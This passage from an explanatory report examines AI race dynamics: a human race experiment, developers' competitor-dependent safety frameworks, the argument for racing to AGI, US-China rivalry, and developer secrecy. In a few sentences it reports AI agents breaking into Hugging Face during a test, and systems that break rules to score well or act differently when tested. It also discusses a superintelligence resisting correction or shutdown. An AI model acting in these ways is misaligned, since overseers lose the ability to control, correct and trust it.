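- All teams feel the same enmity, and none would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

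The model's assumption of a single winner seems the least realistic today, since different developers have repeatedly taken the lead. It would become more realistic if AI began to do most AI research, because a small lead could then quickly grow too large to close. The model may therefore fit future races better.

### A race between human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in a race of this kind. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and about nine on average, and players did not know when it would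 end. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units of experimental money, or the two split the prize if they tied.

Choosing Unsafe also increased the risk of a setback, which wiped out all the earnings of a player who won or tied. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. A player who always chose Unsafe faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

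Players have a strong incentive to choose Unsafe, even when both would do better by staying safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 50 each. A player who chooses Unsafe just once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins by half a step and faces a 10% risk of a setback, so the prize is worth 90 on average. But if both always choose Unsafe, they tie and each faces a 90% risk of losing everything, so the prize is worth only 5 to each on average. At a maximum risk of 10%, by contrast, two players who always choose Unsafe earn slightly more on average than two who always choose Safe, because Unsafe rounds pay more.

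Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before the experiment, and the results did not support them. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected players who were more willing to gamble in a separate test to choose Unsafe more often, but found no significant relationship. They added the 10% group later.

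In 2,888 decisions made by 338 participants from the second round onward, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 to 1.9. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later.

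The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one of the two full models (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). The effect also depended on the player's own last move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates imply that being ahead made them slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

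Because Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, another experiment would need to confirm them. They also caution that the patterns are associations, since each move depends on everything both players did before. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition increases the risks people take.

The results are even harder to apply to companies. Players could see every choice their rival made and how much risk it had built up, whereas a developer sees its rivals' products but few of their internal precautions. Companies also have boards, lawyers, customers and regulators, and they can negotiate with each other. In the experiment, only the player who took a risk could suffer from it, while an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The experiment makes it more plausible that executives copy a rival's risk-taking, but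 it does not measure how often they do.

Fernández Domingos and Han also compared simple strategies in a simulated population. When the maximum risk was 10%, always choosing Unsafe was the most successful strategy. When it was 90%, the most successful strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. If developers follow a similar rule, large penalties for carelessness could keep the industry careful, provided that the main developers start out careful. But this inference is tentative, because the simulation matched the players' behavior best when much of that behavior was random.

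### How safety frameworks treat rivals

Developers' safety frameworks are more direct evidence of how companies respond to competition. These published policies set out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written frameworks that make some safeguards depend on what rivals do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities without comparable safeguards. A model with a High capability, such as helping novices make known biological weapons, needs strong safeguards before release. A model with a Critical capability, such as breaking into many well-defended computer systems without human help, also needs them during development. Before weakening its safeguards, OpenAI must confirm the other developer's release and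 judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The reasoning behind it works best for deliberate misuse. A terrorist needs only one helpful model, so if a rival's model already gives the same help to anyone who asks, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents, because a rival's uncontrollable system does not make OpenAI's any safer. If each of two systems has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%.

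OpenAI's promise to remain more careful than the rival would limit how far companies drive down one another's safety standards, but it also lets the least careful company influence everyone else's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic went further by dropping its older policy's promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. The promise, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was never absolute, since Anthropic could revise the policy and had reserved the right to do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. In May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, and in February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy.

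The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

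Anthropic's argument may be right, but it also suits a company with large spending commitments, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was about safety. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its safety commitments, and that some concluded that no developer's safety promises deserved much trust.

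The new policy still has rules about delay, but they depend on competitors. They cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that case themselves, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

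These rules follow the logic of the race model, in which a larger lead allows more safety. But they don't require a delay when the race is close and some rivals are careless, which is when the model predicts the most danger. They also don't require one when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack this information. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it does not commit to doing so.

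Anthropic's policy makes it harder for the company to use competitors as an excuse in private. Anthropic has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If overall risk from AI is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because other developers' models pose similar risks, the report must explain the comparison and what Anthropic has done to promote regulation. If the comparison is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

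Google DeepMind had made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that Google's own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. A revision that September added harmful manipulation to the list of dangerous capabilities. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

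OpenAI temporarily slowed down in August 2026, despite the competition. In July, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Early evidence also suggested that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. The company also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored.

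The slowdown shows that a leading developer can accept a real disadvantage for safety without a guarantee that its rivals will do the same. But it was short. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had released the model by September 4 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). The slowdown also followed a public security failure, so it is weaker evidence that a company would stop for a danger that had not yet caused such a failure.

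### How competition can improve safety

Competition can also make AI safer when customers want reliable products. A bank will not knowingly buy a model that leaks its records, and a developer with a reputation for such failures may lose sales to a more careful one. Some safety research also improves the product. In 2022, OpenAI researchers found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. Researchers had developed training on human feedback partly to make AI follow human intentions, and every major chatbot developer now uses it.

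The race model can include this effect. If each unit of safety reduces speed by only half a unit, the runner-up has to give up twice as much safety to catch up, so the leader can maintain twice as much. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. If safety doesn't reduce speed at all, the leader can be fully safe.

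Customers mostly reward safety they can see. They notice wrong answers and leaked data, but they can't easily judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon or whether its developer could lose control of it. They may even prefer a model with weaker safeguards, because it refuses fewer requests. Competition for customers is therefore more likely to reduce everyday failures than to prevent rare disasters.

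Companies can also cooperate. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI safety is a collective action problem, in which developers would all benefit from being careful but each may be tempted not to be. Whether cooperation is worthwhile depends on how much a developer trusts its rivals and on what it gets from each combination of choices. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer gets 10 if both it and its rival are careful, 2 if only it is careful, 8 if only it is careless, and 4 if both are careless. If p is the chance that the rival will be careful, being careful is the better choice when

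10p + 2(1 − p) > 8p + 4(1 − p)

or when p is above 50%. If a new liability law reduced the value of being the only careless developer from 8 to 6, a one-in-three chance would be enough. But if being the only careless developer were worth 12, no amount of trust would make being careful the better choice in a single round. A developer would then need a binding agreement, a regulator or the prospect of many future rounds in which its rival could retaliate.

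Companies show some signs of cooperating. OpenAI's 2025 framework credits Anthropic's policy as a model for some of its reports, and Meta's framework as a source for some of its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models for dangerous behavior and published the results. These steps cost the companies little compared with delaying a product. An agreement to delay products together would be much harder, partly because it could break competition law.

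Removing competition would not solve the problem either. A single developer would have no rival to race, but other people would still bear most of the harm from a disaster it caused. Its customers would have no alternative, and no rival would be testing its models or hiring away employees who thought it was being reckless. It would also have a great deal of power over everyone else.

Experts seem to worry about competition and concentrated power about equally. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025, in three rounds so that they could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, competition between developers or states scored 3.49, tied for the highest of 24 risks, and the concentration of power scored 3.47. The experts put the chance that competition would cause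 a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6%, and the chance that concentrated power would at 18%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Those percentages are rough opinions, and the definition of a catastrophe was broad. It included more than a million deaths but also more than $100 billion in financial losses, a much lower threshold. The estimates for the two risks differed more when Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to assume that companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The estimated chance of a catastrophe then fell to 7% for competition but only to 11% for concentrated power. If the experts are right, merging the leading developers to end the race could replace one danger with another that is harder to reduce.

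## The argument for building advanced AI first

Developers and officials often answer calls for caution by arguing that if the United States slows down, China will build the most powerful AI first. They usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every kind of intellectual work, or the superintelligence that might follow it.

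The full argument has five premises:

1. AGI or superintelligence will come soon.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a lasting, decisive advantage.
3. A rival will build it if we do not.
4. Our winning would be better than the rival's winning.
5. Racing raises our chance of winning by enough to justify the danger it adds for everyone.

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), identifies versions of the first four claims as the usual case for racing. The fifth is also needed, because someone can accept the other four and still think a race would be too dangerous.

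### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote one of the best-known versions of this argument, *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). He suggested that AGI might arrive around 2027 and urged the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence well ahead of China, ideally by two years.

That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a race to AGI its top recommendation. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program", with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. All 12 commissioners approved the report. One of them, Michael Kuiken, said in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and that the United States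 had to be the first mover.

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In September 2026 the president declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. OpenAI researchers make a more modest claim in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). They expect AI to reshape the balance of power among nations, which could happen without any country dominating the rest.

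The premise about timing has grown more plausible since Aschenbrenner wrote. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many experts now expect AGI within a decade. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where the government has not tightened security as he expected. Most critics of racing grant that AGI may come soon but dispute the other premises.

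### Whether the first to build it would dominate

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder take over the world. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would give its holder this advantage because billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting gap to the Gulf War of 1991, when the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. If progress ran ten times faster than normal, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of progress at the normal rate.

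Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would overcome those too. He says better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Likewise, no amount of AI-driven growth would make it safe to invade China or the United States. To invade safely, the attacker would have to destroy almost every warhead in a surprise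 attack or block almost every one in flight.

Fearon doubts that any AI could make a government confident of doing either. A disarming attack involves thousands of steps, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. If, for example, an attack took 5,000 independent steps and each had a 99.99% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only about 61%. The target can lower that chance further by using decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks, or hiding bombs in the attacker's own country. It can also choose its moves by tossing a coin in private, which no intelligence can predict without seeing the coin.

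Supporters of racing can reply that Fearon considers only attacks humans can think of. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing but accept this point, comparing people who speculate about the weapons a superintelligence might invent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also says superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" able to disable an enemy's command systems. Fearon answers that if we assume AI could have any power physics permits, racing still makes little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. That is a good reason not to base policy on unlimited speculation, but it does not rule out a wonder weapon.

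Fearon's argument is also compatible with serious losses short of conquest. He accepts that AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally would be even more exposed. Coming second could therefore be harmful, but a country that is merely behind may still catch up, so it has less reason to gamble than one facing permanent domination.

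The size of the lead matters as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that AI at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A rival can stay close by copying methods, training on the leader's outputs or stealing its model weights. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop the most determined efforts of a capable state. Aschenbrenner agrees that China could steal American breakthroughs, so he wants the laboratories locked down. Until that happens, faster American research also speeds up progress for anyone who can steal it.

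His best reason for expecting a large lead is the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating pace. A lead of a few months might then become enormous before a rival could respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such speed would also make the systems harder to control. A government that lost control of its AI would gain no strategic advantage from it.

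A decisive advantage over another nuclear power therefore looks possible but far from assured. It probably requires an intelligence explosion, good security and continued control of the AI.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

China competes hard in AI, but there is less evidence that its government is racing to build superintelligence first. In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, looked for signs of such a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that he found none in public rhetoric or in public evidence about investment and the concentration of resources. He concluded that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

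Chinese policy mostly fits that conclusion. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but set no date for AGI. The reported pressure on DeepSeek to train on Huawei chips also fits, since a government that expected the race to end within a few years would be unlikely to slow down one of its best developers to help a chipmaker.

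Chinese companies, on the other hand, openly pursue the technology. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's goal, and said in 2024 that its main problem was access to advanced chips rather than money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented superintelligence as the company's ultimate aim. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly been required to hand in their passports, which suggests that officials regard the company as a strategic asset.

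China's shortage of chips makes this evidence harder to interpret. The country has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so its government might be unable to spend and build on an American scale even if it badly wanted to race. A secret decision to race also wouldn't appear in public documents. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races already under way, one among companies and the other between the superpowers.

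In 2024, Aschenbrenner forecast that China could become a formidable competitor "if and when" its leaders woke up to AGI, and he expected rapid progress and soaring AI revenues to wake them. Evidence that China is not racing now cannot refute that forecast, but it matters for policy because an American crash program could persuade Chinese leaders to start one of their own. Rendall and colleagues warn of this danger and conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

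Critics of this argument also see mixed signals from Washington. The United States has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that falling behind would be fatal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that there was no AGI race, partly because governments were investing relatively little and researchers still moved freely between laboratories. This is stronger evidence that states are not racing than that companies are not, since companies have paid for most of the build-up.

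How well the premise about rivals holds therefore depends on who "we" are. If OpenAI stopped tomorrow, Anthropic and Google would almost certainly carry on. If every American developer slowed down together, their closest rivals would be Chinese companies, which have far less compute and would need time to catch up. So a company can be right that stopping alone would achieve little, even though the country as a whole has room to slow down.

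### Whose victory would be better

Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence would make dictatorship permanent. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who could refuse orders or join a rebellion, but robots could be perfectly obedient and AI could check every citizen for disloyalty. He points to China's mass detention of Uyghurs, censorship and suppression of Hong Kong's freedoms. He favors democracy because it lets people disagree, experiment and correct mistakes, and does not claim to know that American values are the right ones.

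Most people in democracies would share his preference. But Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home. If obedient robots would protect a Chinese leader from a coup, they would also protect an American president who ignored the courts. The case for an American victory therefore depends on whether checks on the winner's power would survive the race, and a rushed, secret program would weaken them. The preference also matters only if someone can control the superintelligence, since an uncontrolled one would serve neither government.

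### Whether racing is worth the danger

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to build advanced AI: the United States could lose, the race could lead to war, or humans could lose control of the winning AI.

At most one country can win a race to build advanced AI. American developers have far more compute than their rivals, so for now the United States is more likely than not to win. But that advantage is also a reason not to hurry, because a country that is comfortably ahead gains less from extra speed and risks more if it provokes a rival into a greater effort.

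War could start if one side expected the other to gain a decisive advantage. States have sometimes attacked a rising rival before it became too strong. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, examines the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. Leaders who believed that might act on it even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, because their decisions in a crisis would depend on what they believed.

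Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a government would attack. Many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the rival's program, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, so a race would add to tensions where war is already possible.

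Other contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether speed makes war more likely. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI, when neither side knows what the other can do, and that a faster, more open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but a country that expects a decisive advantage has strong reasons to hide its progress.

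The third danger comes from the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Some current systems knowingly break rules to score well on a task, and others can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behavior. Rendall and colleagues fear that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would resist correction, since being switched off would prevent it from achieving almost any goal. How likely this is remains in dispute.

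Racing would leave less time to solve the problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race doubled the speed of development, safety researchers would have only half as long to work with each generation of AI before a stronger one replaced it. Defenders of speed reply that researchers can't study advanced models until they exist, and that those models can also help with the research. This is a fair point about technical work, but it applies much less to passing laws or negotiating with another government, which AI cannot speed up as much.

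Aschenbrenner accepts that losing control is a serious danger and uses it to argue for a large lead. A country two years ahead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make its systems safe, whereas a country two months ahead could not. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this, since in it a larger lead allows more caution. But the leader has to be willing to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment while pursuing AI dominance. A country can also build a lead without racing, because better security and export controls can slow a rival without speeding up anyone's research.

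Whether racing is worth the risk also depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. Suppose our safe victory is worth 1, the rival's safe victory 0.5 and a disaster 0. Without racing, we have a 50% chance of finishing first, and the chance of disaster is 10% whoever wins. The expected value is 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68. If racing raised our chance of finishing first to 80% and the chance of disaster to 20%, the expected value would be 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, so racing would be better. But if the rival's safe victory were worth 0.8, racing would lower the expected value from 0.81 to 0.77. Someone who sees defeat as almost as bad as extinction will accept enormous risks to avoid it, as did some people in the Cold War who said "better dead than Red".

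This calculation treats the rival's behavior as fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider how two countries' choices interact. They first give the payoffs as supporters of racing might see them, then revise them to reflect greater dangers and a less certain advantage:

| Choices | Supporters' payoffs | Revised payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
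| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

With the supporters' payoffs, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice with the revised payoffs.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because in the revised version a country still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 either way, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The case for restraint therefore rests on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's further claim that a country's choice influences its rival's. Suppose China would certainly race if the United States did. Racing would then be worth 1 to the United States, while holding back would be worth 3 times the chance that China held back too. Holding back would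 be better if that chance was above one in three. If China's decision did not depend on America's at all, racing would be at least as good as holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that only the order of their payoffs matters, so the one-in-three figure is just an illustration, but it shows how much the best choice depends on predicting China's response correctly.

A country can also try to stop a rival without racing. One proposal, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power threatens to sabotage any project close to superintelligence. Cyberattacks would come first, and missile strikes on data centers would be a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but they worry that a mistaken belief about what is happening inside a data center could start a war. They also expect that better algorithms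 will eventually reduce the need for large, visible data centers, which would make the threat less effective. They prefer agreements on safety, which Aschenbrenner dismisses as too easy to break when a few months' lead could be decisive.

### How companies use the rivalry

Companies have a commercial reason to stress the Chinese threat, because doing so helps them argue against rules that would cost them money. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race.

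In March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". It also argued that restricting training on copyrighted material would put the United States at a disadvantage. Google told the White House that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

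Politicians have used the same reasoning, though not always successfully. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the country needed the ban to avoid losing to China. The Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry and compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. In the late 1950s, for example, the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than it did. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, *When the Chips Are Down*, which treats technology companies as power brokers in the rivalry. Some people who promote the story of a race probably believe it, and an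 executive can sincerely believe in a threat that is also good for business.

Companies draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry with China depending on what they sell. Nvidia has argued that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Anthropic, which sells no chips, has argued that the rivalry requires stricter export controls, and Amodei publicly opposed the ban on state regulation. Since the same threat can support either more or less government control, citing the rivalry does not settle whether a particular rule is a good idea.

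Abiri argues that deregulating for the sake of the race makes sense only if leads last, regulation seriously slows innovation, and the extra speed makes the country safer. On the first condition, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is good evidence that leads can shrink quickly, but a percentage gap in scores is a poor measure of how many months behind a developer is, and American companies still had the two highest-scoring models in November 2026. On the second condition, much of the research on how regulation affects innovation concerns environmental rules. Those rules often pushed companies toward better technology at modest cost, but a rule that delayed a training run might not have the same effect.

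Abiri's third and most persuasive point is that removing safeguards also makes it easier for hostile states and terrorists to obtain dangerous capabilities. Developing a model quickly does not make a country safer if its enemies can soon use the same model to attack it.

The rivalry is still real. China and the United States are preparing for a possible war over Taiwan, China's military has sought to use DeepSeek's models, and smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips into China. American officials would have reason to worry about Chinese AI even if no company profited from saying so. These facts support protecting model weights and controlling chip exports much more directly than they support abolishing safety tests. How much a safety rule weakens developers' competitive position depends on how long it delays them and how far ahead they are. A two-week pause like OpenAI's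 in August 2026 would eliminate a two-week lead but only slightly reduce a six-month lead.

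## What developers keep secret, and the effects

Governments and companies know their rivals' progress and precautions mostly from what those rivals choose to publish. Developers keep several kinds of information secret, for different reasons:

| What a developer may hide | Main reasons | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Rivals could copy them | Outsiders cannot reproduce or check results |
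| Training data | Copyright suits, commercial value | Outsiders cannot tell whether a model had already seen the test questions |
| Model weights | Theft, misuse, lost sales | Only the developer can fully inspect or modify the model |
| Capabilities | Rivals or officials might react | Society has less time to prepare |
| Unreleased models | Unfinished safety tests, competition | A few people use abilities that nobody else knows about |
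| Safety incidents | Lawsuits, bad publicity | Other developers can repeat the same mistake |

A developer can be open about one of these and closed about another. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its weights but not its training data. Not all ignorance about AI comes from secrecy. Tran (2026) points out in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that even someone with full access to a model's weights may be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer.

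### From open publication to closure

When OpenAI's founders announced the organization in 2015, they said they would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Large companies also published a great deal at the time. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) noted that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Publishing helped these companies recruit, because researchers build their reputations on papers.

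OpenAI became more closed in stages. In February 2019 it withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released that version in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In 2020 it described GPT-3's size and training data in a paper but did not release the weights. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

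OpenAI's leaders had expected the company to become less open. In a 2016 email that OpenAI later released, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that sharing less would make sense as they got closer to building advanced AI. Other developers have also become less open. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month wait before publishing strategically important papers on generative AI. OpenAI did release two open-weight models that August, but they were not its best models.

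### How much developers disclose now

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their leading models. Of the questions, 34 cover the data, compute and other resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects after release. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then respond with corrections or new information, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

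The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025, but the scores are not directly comparable. Of the 100 questions in 2025, 55 were new, only nine were unchanged, and some had become stricter. The 2025 edition also added companies that disclose little, such as xAI, and only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before.

Scores fell at six companies that both editions covered, by 2 points at Amazon, 5 at Anthropic, 6 at Google, 14 at OpenAI, 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral. The new questions could also explain part of these drops. The clearest evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped publishing facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

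The index is more useful for comparing companies within one year. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. On the 34 questions about resources, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored no more than three points each. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business, but IBM has no lead in frontier AI to protect. The index gives every answer equal weight, so naming a cloud provider counts as much as revealing the main sources of licensed data.

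Other measures also show that disclosure is low. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. Stanford HAI also reports that most leading models score between 2 and 16 out of 100 on an openness index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Only two of the models Stanford HAI charts earn any points for openness about pre-training data, even though many of the others have open weights.

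### Why developers keep secrets

Developers keep methods secret partly for financial reasons, since rivals can use a published method without paying for the experiments behind it. Tran cites an estimate that open models trail closed ones by five to twelve months and calls secrecy a competitive asset. Part of that gap probably comes from the closed developers' larger supply of compute, so the gap does not measure the value of secrecy alone. But AI prices fall so quickly that even a few months' lead is valuable.

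Secrecy about data also protects developers from lawsuits. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A public list of training sources would help other copyright holders find out whether they have a claim.

The risk of misuse is a good reason to protect the weights of a dangerous model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious customers and ban them, whereas anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. A company cannot take weights back once people have downloaded them. The risk of misuse is a much weaker reason to hide how often a model fails or where its training text came from.

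Governments impose some of the secrecy. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment someone creates it, so a developer that works with the government to test whether its model can provide dangerous information about these weapons cannot publish the questions or the answers.

### Distillation

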